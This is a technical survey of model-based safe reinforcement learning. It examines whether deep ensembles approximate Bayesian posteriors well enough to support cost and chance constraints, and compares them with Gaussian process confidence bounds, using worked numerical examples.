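# Deep ensembles as approximate posteriors for constraint satisfaction in model-based safe reinforcement learning

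## Constraints, learned dynamics and ensembles

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Safe reinforcement learning also aims to keep harm within bounds, either in the finished policy or throughout learning. Many safe reinforcement learning methods use a dynamics model, a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. This model is often a deep ensemble, a set of neural networks trained separately on the same task. These methods treat disagreement among the networks as a sign that data are scarce, and judge the agent's plans more cautiously where it occurs.

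The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Each state $s$ and action $a$ carries a cost $c(s,a)$ as well as a reward $r(s,a)$. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi, f^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi, f^*) \le d, \qquad J_c(\pi, f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

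Here $\pi$ is the policy, $T$ the length of an episode, $d$ the cost limit and $f^*$ the true dynamics. $J_r$ is the same expected sum with rewards in place of costs. The expectation averages over starting states and randomness in the environment. The agent does not know $f^*$, so it cannot compute the expected cost that it must keep within $d$.

### Three kinds of safety requirement

A limit on expected total cost suits harms that add up and are tolerable in moderation. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates cumulative constraints with an electric car whose energy use must stay below the battery's charge until it reaches a charging station. Because the limit applies only to the average, a car that meets it may still run out of charge on one trip in five.

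A chance constraint requires that the probability of a bad event, such as entering an unsafe state at any time in the episode, be at most some $\delta$. A stricter constraint requires the agent to avoid certain states at every step with probability one. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven formulations in all, and most of the others are variations on these.

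Suppose the cost is 1 for every step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. Policy A enters the unsafe region in 10% of episodes and leaves after one step. Policy B enters it in 1% of episodes but stays for ten steps. Both have an expected total cost of 0.1 per episode, although A is ten times as likely to commit a violation. Neither policy satisfies a ban on all violations.

The requirements are related, though only in one direction. An episode with any violation contains at least one unsafe step, so the probability of a violation cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps:

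$$\Pr[\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe}] \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

Keeping the expected number of unsafe states below $\delta$ therefore guarantees the chance constraint at level $\delta$. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this into the cost function by assigning a cost of $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe one. Over $T+1$ states, $N$ of them unsafe, the costs sum to $N-\delta$, so the chance constraint holds if the expected sum is at most zero. Discounting costs by a factor $\gamma$ per step weakens the guarantee by an amount of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$. The converse does not hold, since policy B satisfies a 1% chance constraint but has an expected number of unsafe states of 0.1, ten times $\delta$.

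If the costs in a CMDP are non-negative, setting the cost limit to zero forbids incurring any cost, because the expected cost is zero only if positive costs occur with probability zero. With unbounded noise, however, some small probability of failure usually remains whatever the agent does. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) therefore require the system to stay in safe states with high probability over a finite horizon.

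Expected total cost remains the most common choice, largely because it has the same form as expected reward, so the same estimators and much of the same theory apply. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, consider it insufficient in many settings, and Eisele and colleagues point to collision avoidance, where a single violation can be catastrophic. A CMDP guarantee applies only to an average, which is easy to overlook.

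Vignola and colleagues require $J_c(\pi_n, f^*) \le d$ for the policy $\pi_n$ of every learning episode $n$, including the first. This is impossible without prior knowledge, because an agent that assumes nothing about its environment has no grounds to call any action safe. They therefore assume a prior class of models that contains the true dynamics, and at least one policy that stays below the limit $d$ by some margin under every model in that class.

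### Learning and planning inside a model

In model-based methods, the agent repeatedly fits a dynamics model to the data it has collected, uses the model to choose its behaviour, acts in the real environment, and adds the results to its data.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, an influential method that plans with an ensemble of learned dynamics models. PETS runs one trial with a random controller and fits the ensemble to the resulting data. At each time step of the next trial, it generates many candidate action sequences, simulates each one through the ensemble and scores it by predicted reward. It executes only the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the next state. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, PETS needed about 8 times fewer samples than Soft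 Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization, two standard algorithms that learn without a dynamics model.

A year later, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) introduced MBPO in *When to Trust Your Model*. MBPO uses the ensemble to train a policy instead of planning at each step. It starts short simulated trajectories, or rollouts, from states the agent has visited, and trains the policy on the simulated transitions with an ordinary policy-learning algorithm. Neither PETS nor MBPO has a safety constraint. Safe variants must also predict cost. In *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) train a classifier on recorded violations and use it with an ensemble to discard action sequences that look unsafe.

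A policy that is safe in the model can be unsafe in the world, and searching for a good policy makes this more likely than the model's average error would suggest. Suppose twenty candidate policies all have a true expected cost of 12 against a limit of 10, and the model's estimates are normally distributed around 12 with a standard deviation of 2. About three of the twenty will appear to satisfy the limit, only because the model underestimates their cost. Liu and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a robot that can reach its goal faster by passing close to a fire. A small prediction error can make the fast route appear safe, and the search then favours it for its higher reward. This problem is usually called model exploitation.

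As the policy improves, it also reaches states that earlier policies never visited, where the model has little training data. Janner and colleagues trained a model on one policy's data and tested it on later policies without retraining. The model's error rose as the policies diverged, but more slowly when the original dataset was larger. When the task involves only reward, training corrects such errors because a trial that earns less than predicted supplies the data needed to fix the model. With a safety constraint, collecting that data may involve violating the constraint.

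One could try to cover all of this with a worst-case allowance. Janner and colleagues prove that true return is at least the model's predicted return minus a term $C$. The same argument applied to cost gives

$$J_c(\text{true}) \le J_c(\text{model}) + C, \qquad C = \frac{2\gamma c_{\max}(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 c_{\max}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma},$$

where both costs are discounted sums and $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step. The quantity $\epsilon_m$ bounds the model's average error on the policy that gathered the data, and $\epsilon_\pi$ bounds how far the new policy departs from that one. Both use total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event.

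With $\gamma = 0.99$, $c_{\max} = 1$, an unchanged policy and a model error of only 0.01, $C$ is 198. No policy can incur a discounted cost above 100, so the bound is correct but uninformative. A useful allowance has to be larger where the model is less accurate, which requires an estimate of the error at each state and action. Practitioners can't measure this error directly without knowing the true dynamics, so they use ensemble disagreement as a proxy.

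### Training a probabilistic ensemble

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed deep ensembles as a simple alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which place a probability distribution over a network's weights. In their recipe for predicting a number $y$ from an input $x$, each network has two outputs, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the Gaussian likelihood, which for one data point is

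$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y - \mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \text{constant}.$$

A larger variance reduces the second term, which penalizes error in the mean, but increases the first. For a fixed mean, the loss is lowest when $\sigma^2(x)$ equals the average squared error at $x$, so training fits the variance to the spread of observations around the network's own prediction. In a dynamics model, $x$ is the current state and action, $y$ is the next state (or, in PETS, the change in state), and the network outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate of $y$.

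Something must make the ensemble members differ. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks on the full dataset, each with different random initial weights and a different shuffling of the data. They found that bootstrap resampling made performance worse. A bootstrap sample draws $N$ points with replacement from a dataset of $N$, so it contains only about 63% of the distinct points. Chua and colleagues also used five members but gave each its own bootstrap sample, as did MBPO. *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2023) varied only the initial weights in its work with autonomous vehicles and wheeled robots.

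Whether ensemble members share all their training data determines what their disagreement can reveal. If they do, disagreement can show how much the prediction depends on initialisation, but it does not directly show how the prediction would change if the agent had collected different data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that existing methods each capture only some of the sources of variance, which makes their estimates incomplete and hard to interpret.

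Chua and colleagues fitted an ensemble to 2,000 noisy points from a sine curve, leaving a gap in the middle. The members' means agreed near the points and tended to separate far from them, as desired. However, their variance outputs sometimes collapsed to zero or became extremely large away from the data, where no term in the loss controls them. PETS keeps these variances between the lowest and highest values found on the training data.

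### Splitting the variance

Prediction errors have two sources that call for different responses. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment, which more data will not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data and shrinks as data accumulate. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) uses the example of a weather forecaster, who can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% from so little data that the estimate itself is in doubt.

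An ensemble offers an estimate of each. Pick one of $B$ members at random, then draw a prediction $y$ from that member's Gaussian, with mean $\mu_b$ and variance $\sigma_b^2$. Writing $\bar\mu$ for the average of the means, we have $\mathbb{E}[y] = \bar\mu$ and $\mathbb{E}[y^2] = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b(\sigma_b^2 + \mu_b^2)$. Subtracting $\bar\mu^2$ from the latter gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_b \sigma_b^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_b (\mu_b - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

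This is the law of total variance. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) used it to separate the two parts in Bayesian neural networks. The spread of the ensemble is the square root of the epistemic part.

Suppose five ensemble members predict a robot's distance from a wall after its next move as 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.2. The average is 1.0. The squared deviations are 0.04, 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.04, so the epistemic variance is 0.10/5 = 0.02. The aleatoric variance is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.06. The epistemic standard deviation is therefore about 0.14 metres, and the total standard deviation is about 0.24 metres.

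If any distance below 0.5 metres is unsafe, the probability of a violation, averaged over the members, is about 2%. The true probability is about 0.02% if the 1.2-metre member is right and 6.7% if the 0.8-metre member is right. A designer who allows at most a 5% chance of violation would therefore accept the move based on the average but reject it based on the 0.8-metre member's prediction. Noise varies between attempts and tends to average out, but a model error stays the same each time the robot repeats the move, until new data correct it. Low disagreement does not guarantee safety either. Kim and colleagues note that a robot should also avoid places where the members agree that the outcome is highly random.

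The aleatoric and epistemic labels under the formula may be misleading, because the identity is exact but describes only the ensemble's own predictions, not the true dynamics. Jiménez and colleagues trained a deep ensemble on a synthetic curve with a region that was nearly free of noise but hard to fit. The networks systematically missed the curve there and predicted a larger variance to account for the error, so the aleatoric estimate came out too high while the epistemic estimate stayed low. A safety margin based on ensemble spread alone would have been thin in that region, where the model was wrong despite having training data.

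### From calibration to constraint

The usual test of such estimates is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model issues many 90% intervals, about 90% of them contain the true outcome. Calibration is separate from accuracy, since even a vague forecast can be calibrated. It is also an average over a set of inputs, which a policy does not sample at random. A model whose intervals are too narrow in 1% of states may pass the test, yet optimisation can steer the agent into those states. Papers on safe exploration therefore often use "well calibrated" for a stronger property, uniform coverage, in which the true dynamics lie within the stated bounds at every state and action at once.

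In the wall example, suppose the true average distance is 0.6 metres, with the same noise, and no ensemble member predicted it. The model's error is then 0.4 metres, nearly three times the spread, and the robot ends up too close to the wall on about 31% of attempts instead of 2%. This happens even though the calculation inside the model was correct. Whether a method that relies on spread can keep a real cost below its limit depends on how often, along the paths the policy takes, the epistemic part is too small to cover the model's real error.

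## In what sense an ensemble approximates a Bayesian posterior

Ensemble spread would have a precise meaning if the members were random draws from a Bayesian posterior. In Bayesian inference, a designer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the models that seem plausible before any data arrive, and updates it with the data to obtain a posterior. For a network with weights $\theta$ that computes the dynamics $f_\theta$, and a set of recorded transitions $\mathcal{D}$, Bayes' rule gives

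$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is the prior, and the likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the data under the network $f_\theta$. Each $\theta$ implies an expected cost $J_c(\pi, f_\theta)$ for a policy $\pi$, so the posterior implies a probability that the policy exceeds the cost limit $d$. The share of ensemble members that predict a cost above $d$ would be an estimate of this probability.

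Ordinary ensemble training does not sample from this distribution. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) analyses an idealised case in which the loss has separate local minima and training takes infinitely small gradient steps. The probability that a member reaches a given minimum is then the share of random starting weights that lead downhill to it, regardless of how well that minimum fits the data. If 70% of starting weights lead to one of two minima, about 70% of the members will end up there, even if its log-likelihood is 5 lower than the other's. A posterior with a flat prior and two basins of the same shape would give that basin less than 1% of the probability. Real networks have connected valleys rather than separate minima, but where a member ends up still depends on its starting weights.

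### A linear model with two weights

The exact posterior of a linear model with two weights can be computed by hand. Let $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \varepsilon$, with independent $N(0,1)$ priors on the weights and a noise variance of 0.25. The only observation is a value $y$ at $x = (1, 0)$, so it gives information only about $w_1$. With Gaussian priors and noise, precisions (inverse variances) add. The posterior precision of $w_1$ is therefore $1 + 1/0.25 = 5$, so its posterior variance is 0.2 and its posterior mean is $0.8y$. The variance of $w_2$ remains at its prior value of 1.

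Now suppose each ensemble member starts with random weights drawn from the prior and minimises $(y - w_1)^2$ by gradient descent. The gradient has no $w_2$ component, so $w_2$ keeps its starting value and has the correct variance of 1 across members. But every member reaches $w_1 = y$, so the variance of $w_1$ is 0. The ensemble captures uncertainty about what the data do not cover but misses the uncertainty caused by noise in the data. A separate variance output would not fix this, because it describes the noise in future observations, not the error that past noise has caused in $w_1$.

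Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a recipe that restores the missing part. Each member gets its own noisy copy of the target, $\tilde{y} = y + \eta$ with $\eta \sim N(0, 0.25)$, and its own random anchor $(a_1, a_2)$ from the prior. It then minimises

$$\frac{(\tilde{y} - w_1)^2}{0.25} + (w_1 - a_1)^2 + (w_2 - a_2)^2.$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $w_1 = 0.8\tilde{y} + 0.2a_1$ and $w_2 = a_2$. The variance of $w_1$ is then $0.64 \times 0.25 + 0.04 \times 1 = 0.2$, and its mean is $0.8y$. Each member is an exact posterior sample, and the same holds for any linear model with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise. Leaving out either ingredient gives the wrong variance:

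| Training method | Variance of $w_1$ | Variance of $w_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact posterior | 0.2 | 1 |
| Random starts, no regularisation | 0 | 1 |
| Regularisation towards zero | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy targets, random starts | 0.25 | 1 |
| Random anchors, original target | 0.04 | 1 |
| Noisy targets and random anchors | 0.2 | 1 |

Regularisation towards zero, the usual form of weight decay, does worst because it gives the loss a single minimum, to which all members converge. The loss of a neural network has many minima, so ensemble members can still differ under weight decay. The bootstrap samples in PETS and MBPO are a rough substitute for noisy targets. With one observation, every bootstrap sample is identical and the variance of $w_1$ stays at 0, but with many observations at the same input, the variance comes close to the right value.

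### Very wide networks

A neural network's output is not linear in its weights, so none of this carries over automatically. It does carry over in part to very wide networks, whose weights move so little during training that a linear approximation holds. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied ensembles in this limit. The neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x, x')$ measures how much a training step on the error at $x'$ changes the prediction at $x$. With squared-error loss, training inputs $X$ and targets $Y$, a fully trained member is

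$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) - \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1}\,(f_0(X) - Y),$$

where $f_0$ is the random function that the network computes before training. Training removes the errors of $f_0$ at the data points and extends the correction to other inputs through $\Theta$. Whatever remains of $f_0$ is what makes the members disagree.

This would be a sample from a Gaussian process posterior if the covariance of $f_0$ were proportional to $\Theta$. (A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.) But the covariance of $f_0$ is a different kernel $K$, which equals only the final layer's contribution to $\Theta$, even though training changes every layer. Even infinitely many infinitely wide members would therefore not form a Bayesian posterior.

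He et al. fix this by adding to each member an untrained random function with covariance $\Theta - K$. For noiseless data, the trained members are then exact samples from the posterior under a prior with covariance $\Theta$. For noisy data, training also requires regularisation and noise added to the targets, as in the linear case.

For noiseless data, they also prove that the modified ensemble's covariance is at least as large as a standard ensemble's, which is at least as large as that of the exact posterior with prior covariance $K$. The ordering holds for whole covariance matrices, so it applies to the variance of any weighted sum of predictions across states, which is useful when costs add up along a trajectory. Whether a standard wide ensemble is overconfident therefore depends on which posterior it is compared with, since its covariance lies between those of two legitimate posteriors.

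He and colleagues tested their ensembles on flight delays from 2008, training on the first 700,000 records. Their ensembles predicted slightly worse than standard ensembles when the test data resembled the training data, and better as the test data drifted away from it. The theory assumes that a network's internal features barely change during training, which is doubtful for networks of practical width.

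### Randomised priors, anchors and repulsion

For ordinary networks, Osband and colleagues propose randomised prior functions. Member $k$ outputs $f_{\theta_k}(x) + p_k(x)$, where $p_k$ is a randomly initialised network with frozen weights. Training updates only $f_{\theta_k}$, using noisy or resampled data, so that the sum fits the observations. Where there are no observations, the frozen networks tend to keep the members' predictions different. In a linear model, this method is equivalent to anchoring.

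The motivation for random priors was exploration. If an agent has never seen a reward, every bootstrap sample contains only zeros, and all members may predict zero reward everywhere. Likewise, an agent that has never violated its constraint could train an ensemble of cost predictors that all predict zero cost in every state. A random prior makes this less likely. He et al. note that the method still leaves out the variance of the earlier layers.

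Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, use random anchors without noisy targets, which is the case with variance 0.04 in the table. Anchors with variance 5 along $w_1$ could make up the difference, since $0.04 \times 5 = 0.2$. Choosing that variance requires knowing in advance how tightly the data will constrain each weight, which is infeasible for a neural network. Pearce and colleagues show that, under Gaussian assumptions, an ensemble with anchors drawn from the plain prior has the right mean but generally too little variance. In a two-weight model it also overstates the correlation between weights. Both errors vanish for weights that the data do not affect and for perfectly correlated weights, and Pearce and colleagues argue that neural networks contain some of each. *Which Model to Trust* (2021) adopted anchored ensembles as dynamics models for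 reinforcement learning, in the expectation of better-calibrated uncertainty estimates.

Repulsive ensembles, from D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, train the members jointly. Each step moves member $i$ towards higher posterior density and away from the others:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \epsilon\left(\nabla_{\theta_i} \log p(\theta_i \mid \mathcal{D}) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{\theta_i} k(\theta_i, \theta_j)}{\sum_j k(\theta_i, \theta_j)}\right).$$

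The kernel $k$ is large for members that are close together. Without the second term, every member would climb to a peak of the posterior, but with it the distribution of the members converges to the posterior as their number goes to infinity.

But distance between weights is a poor measure of diversity, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb et al., 2026) shows in a simplified network that the posterior variance of each weight approaches its prior variance as hidden units are added, even when the data determine the function. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also apply the repulsion to the members' predictions. On a one-dimensional regression problem, this version matched a Monte Carlo reference more closely than standard ensembles, which understated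 the uncertainty between clusters of data.

These guarantees may matter little at realistic ensemble sizes. Wild and colleagues compared plain ensembles with two variants that provably converge, one with added noise and one with noise and repulsion, on eight regression datasets. No method consistently performed best. They attribute this to a neural network's loss having far more minima than an ensemble has members. In a toy problem with 2,000 minima and 20 members, 16 members each had a separate minimum, and their positions were nearly the same under all three methods.

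### Are ensembles Bayesian?

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, make the best-known case that they are. A Bayesian prediction averages over the posterior,

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta,$$

and ordinary training approximates this integral with a single point. Standard variational inference fits a simple distribution, often a Gaussian, around one solution, where nearby networks tend to make similar predictions. Ensemble members come from different regions of weight space and differ more, so a few of them can approximate the integral better.

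Recent measurements are consistent with this. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) studied networks pretrained to make predictions on new datasets. Within the range of the pretraining data, ensembling improved a log-likelihood score by 1.7–3.1% over the average member. A variational method that explores around one solution improved the score by 0.2–2.5% over its central estimate.

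*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) goes further and argues that ensembles are exactly Bayesian if the prior is learned from the data. If a prior puts all its mass on weights with the same likelihood, Bayes' rule leaves it unchanged. A prior over networks that all reach the maximum likelihood meets this condition.

The proof is correct, but it is of little use to a designer who needs a safety margin. In the linear example, the learned prior puts all its mass on $w_1 = y$, as if the noisy measurement were known to be exact. A single maximum-likelihood network with no spread would also count as a Bayesian posterior in this sense. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that such priors arguably trivialise Bayesian inference, and that their result does not show which of them gives the best uncertainty estimates.

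If the prior is fixed in advance, there is a strong case that ensembles don't approximate the Bayesian posterior. Wild and colleagues conclude that standard ensembles are not Bayesian in any commonly accepted sense, and He and colleagues conclude the same for wide networks. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) adds that ensembles don't converge to the true posterior even with infinitely many members, although they often outperform variational inference.

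A posterior's epistemic uncertainty should grow when the model becomes more flexible, because more functions then fit the same data. In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) found that it shrank as networks grew in their classification experiments, both for ensembles and for the other methods they tested. They attribute this to poor approximation of the posterior. If the same happens with dynamics models, switching to a larger network could reduce the ensemble's spread, and with it the safety margin, without any new data.

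The two camps disagree mostly about whether the prior may depend on the data. A safety constraint calls for a prior that does not. The designer needs to know which dangerous dynamics the data have ruled out, and a prior that already excludes those dynamics cannot show this.

### Comparison with long Monte Carlo runs

How far ensembles fall short in practice has to be measured. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) approximated the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that converges to the exact posterior if it runs long enough. A single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, so they spread the work over 512 specialised processors. The networks classified small images and film reviews.

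Ensemble predictions were closer to this reference than those of standard variational inference, and about as close as those of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampling method that adds noise to gradient descent and needs less computation than the reference. The ensembles still differed from the reference, which predicted better on ordinary test data. However, the Monte Carlo reference did surprisingly badly on shifted data. An ensemble that matched it perfectly would have had the same weakness, so a faithful posterior does not guarantee safety when the prior or the model is wrong.

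The reference posterior is itself uncertain. Independent runs agreed well on most predictions for ordinary test images, but *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) compared the same runs on corrupted images and found that their accuracy differed by up to 8%. The runs had probably not converged to a single answer on the corrupted images, and a safety method relies on the posterior most when inputs are unfamiliar.

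Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether disagreement between members adds information beyond the members' own uncertainty. Members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, as expected. But disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar images when the members' average uncertainty was equal. A single larger network also matched the ensemble's accuracy and uncertainty estimates.

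This result suggests that disagreement may not explain every gain that ensembles show on benchmarks. It probably does not mean that one large network could replace an ensemble of dynamics models. The experiments covered only image classifiers, and Chua and colleagues found that the variance output of a regression network can collapse or explode far from the training data.

### What a constraint needs from a posterior

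Izmailov and colleagues caution that strong benchmark results do not imply an accurate approximation of the Bayesian average. Wilson and Izmailov argue that accurate prediction is possible without posterior samples or a faithful approximation of the posterior. That is reasonable for prediction, which is usually scored one input at a time, but satisfying a cost constraint depends on errors at many states together and on models that are improbable but dangerous.

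In the linear example, suppose $y$ is the cost of one step and the agent has observed it 25 times at $x = (1, 0)$. The posterior variance of $w_1$ is $1/(1 + 25/0.25) \approx 0.0099$. Adding the noise gives a variance of about 0.26 for the next cost. The unregularised ensemble, given the correct noise level, predicts a variance of 0.25. The average log-likelihoods of the two predictions differ by less than 0.001, which few benchmarks could detect.

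A policy that spends 100 steps at this input has an expected total cost of $100w_1$, with a posterior standard deviation of about 10. The ensemble's standard deviation is 0 because every member has fitted the same $w_1$. A method with the correct variance at each step would still give a standard deviation of about 1 instead of 10 if it treated the errors at different steps as independent.

An approximation can also miss the tail of the posterior without a prediction benchmark revealing it. Suppose 97% of the posterior lies on models in which a policy has a cost of about 8, and 3% on models in which its cost is 30, with a limit of 10. The average cost of 8.66 is under the limit, but a designer who tolerates only a 1% chance of exceeding the limit should reject the policy. An approximation without the high-cost models would accept it, and five ensemble members would usually include none of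 those models even if they were exact posterior samples. If the true environment is one of the low-cost models, leaving out the high-cost ones raises the log-likelihood of a prediction by up to 0.03. The approximation that misses the danger would therefore score slightly better on a prediction benchmark in about 97 cases out of 100.

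## Gaussian process confidence bounds and what changes when an ensemble replaces them

An approximate posterior that misses improbable but dangerous models can't support a proof of safety. Most proofs in safe exploration therefore use a Gaussian process as the dynamics model. Under stated assumptions, its error has a bound that holds at every state and action at once. Many practical algorithms keep the structure of these proofs but replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble.

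### Gaussian process regression

The designer first chooses a kernel $k(z, z')$, the prior covariance between the unknown function's values at two inputs. Here an input $z$ is a state together with an action. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, $k(z,z') = \exp(-\|z-z'\|^2 / 2\ell^2)$, whose length-scale $\ell$ sets how far apart two inputs must be before their values are nearly unrelated. After $n$ observations $y$ with noise variance $\lambda$, the posterior mean and variance at $z$ are

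$$\mu_n(z) = k_n(z)^\top (K_n + \lambda I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma_n^2(z) = k(z,z) - k_n(z)^\top (K_n + \lambda I)^{-1} k_n(z).$$

The matrix $K_n$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of observed inputs, and the vector $k_n(z)$ holds the kernel values between $z$ and each observed input. A dynamics model typically uses one Gaussian process for each coordinate of the state.

With $\ell = 1$, $\lambda = 0.25$ and a single observation at $z = 0$, the variance falls from its prior value of 1 to 0.2 at the observed input and to about 0.71 at a distance of 1. At a distance of 3 it is still almost exactly 1. With this kernel, uncertainty always returns to its prior level far from the data, whereas nothing in ordinary ensemble training forces the members to disagree there. The formula for $\sigma_n^2$ also does not contain $y$, so for a fixed kernel the intervals are no wider when the observations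 contradict the model than when they agree with it.

### A bound that holds everywhere at once

An interval of two posterior standard deviations around the mean contains the true value about 95% of the time if the true function is a sample from the prior. But real dynamics are one fixed function, and a safety proof has to hold for that function. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved a bound that holds for a fixed function, for a learner that searches for the input with the highest reward. In their theorem only the noise is random, and the Gaussian prior is used only to compute $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$.

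Vignola and colleagues state the version for dynamics with $d_x$ state coordinates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every coordinate $j$, every input $z$ and every amount of data $n$ satisfy

$$|f^*_j(z) - \mu_{n,j}(z)| \le \beta_n \sigma_{n,j}(z), \qquad \beta_n = B + \sqrt{2\left(\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(d_x/\delta)\right)}.$$

Chowdhury and Gopalan also multiply the square root by $R$, a bound on the size of the noise; here $R = 1$. The probability $\delta$ applies to the whole learning process, not to a single prediction.

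The constant $B$ limits how large and how rough the true function can be. The theorem applies to functions that are weighted sums of kernel functions, $g(z) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(z_i, z)$, and $B$ bounds the norm $\|g\|_k = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j k(z_i, z_j)}$. The space of such functions is called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). With the squared exponential kernel and $B = 1$, the function stays between −1 and 1. If $\ell = 1$ as well, it can't change by more than about 0.1 over a distance of 0.1.

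The maximum information gain $\gamma_n$ is the most information that $n$ observations can provide about the function, $\gamma_n = \max \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det(I + K_n/\lambda)$, where the maximum is over all choices of inputs. It is unrelated to the discount factor $\gamma$. For the squared exponential kernel, $\gamma_n$ grows only as a power of $\ln n$.

For $B = 1$, $\gamma_n = 20$, $d_x = 4$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is $\ln 80 \approx 4.38$, so

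$$\beta_n = 1 + \sqrt{2 \times 25.38} \approx 8.1.$$

About 58 observations at unrelated inputs would provide a gain of 20 if signal and noise had equal variance. The failure probability has little effect by comparison. Cutting $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.0001 raises $\beta_n$ only to about 8.9.

The two terms of $\beta_n$ correspond to two sources of error. Even without noise, the posterior mean would miss the true function because it shrinks towards the prior, and this error is at most $B\sigma_n(z)$. Chowdhury and Gopalan show that the additional error from noise is at most $\sigma_n(z)$ times a number that summarises all the noise so far. This number does not depend on $z$, so one bound on it covers every input. They bound it for all $n$ simultaneously, which matters because the agent decides where to go next from noisy data it has already seen.

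Uniform coverage requires wide intervals. Assuming $B = 1$ and $k(z,z) = 1$ already limits the function to ±1, and an interval of $\pm 8.1\sigma_n$ is narrower than that only where $\sigma_n$ is below about 0.12. With a noise variance of 1, reducing $\sigma_n$ to that level takes about 65 observations of the same input.

### From coverage to a safe policy

Let $\mathcal{Q}_n$ be the set of all dynamics functions within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the mean. If the true dynamics belong to this set, then for every policy $\pi$

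$$J_c(\pi, f^*) \le \max_{f \in \mathcal{Q}_n} J_c(\pi, f).$$

A policy whose worst-case cost is at most $d$ is therefore safe. The inequality holds for all policies simultaneously, so the agent's search can't find an unsafe policy that meets this worst-case limit. Uniform coverage thus rules out the model exploitation that average calibration permits.

Computing the maximum is usually intractable. Two early methods avoid it by imposing constraints on states instead of on expected total cost.

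Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, define safety as staying in a region from which the policy always brings the system back to a target state. They use a Lyapunov function $v$, which, like an energy, is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If $v$ falls at every step from every state with $v \le c$ except the target, a system that starts in this region can never leave it. They assume that the dynamics are deterministic and only the measurements are noisy.

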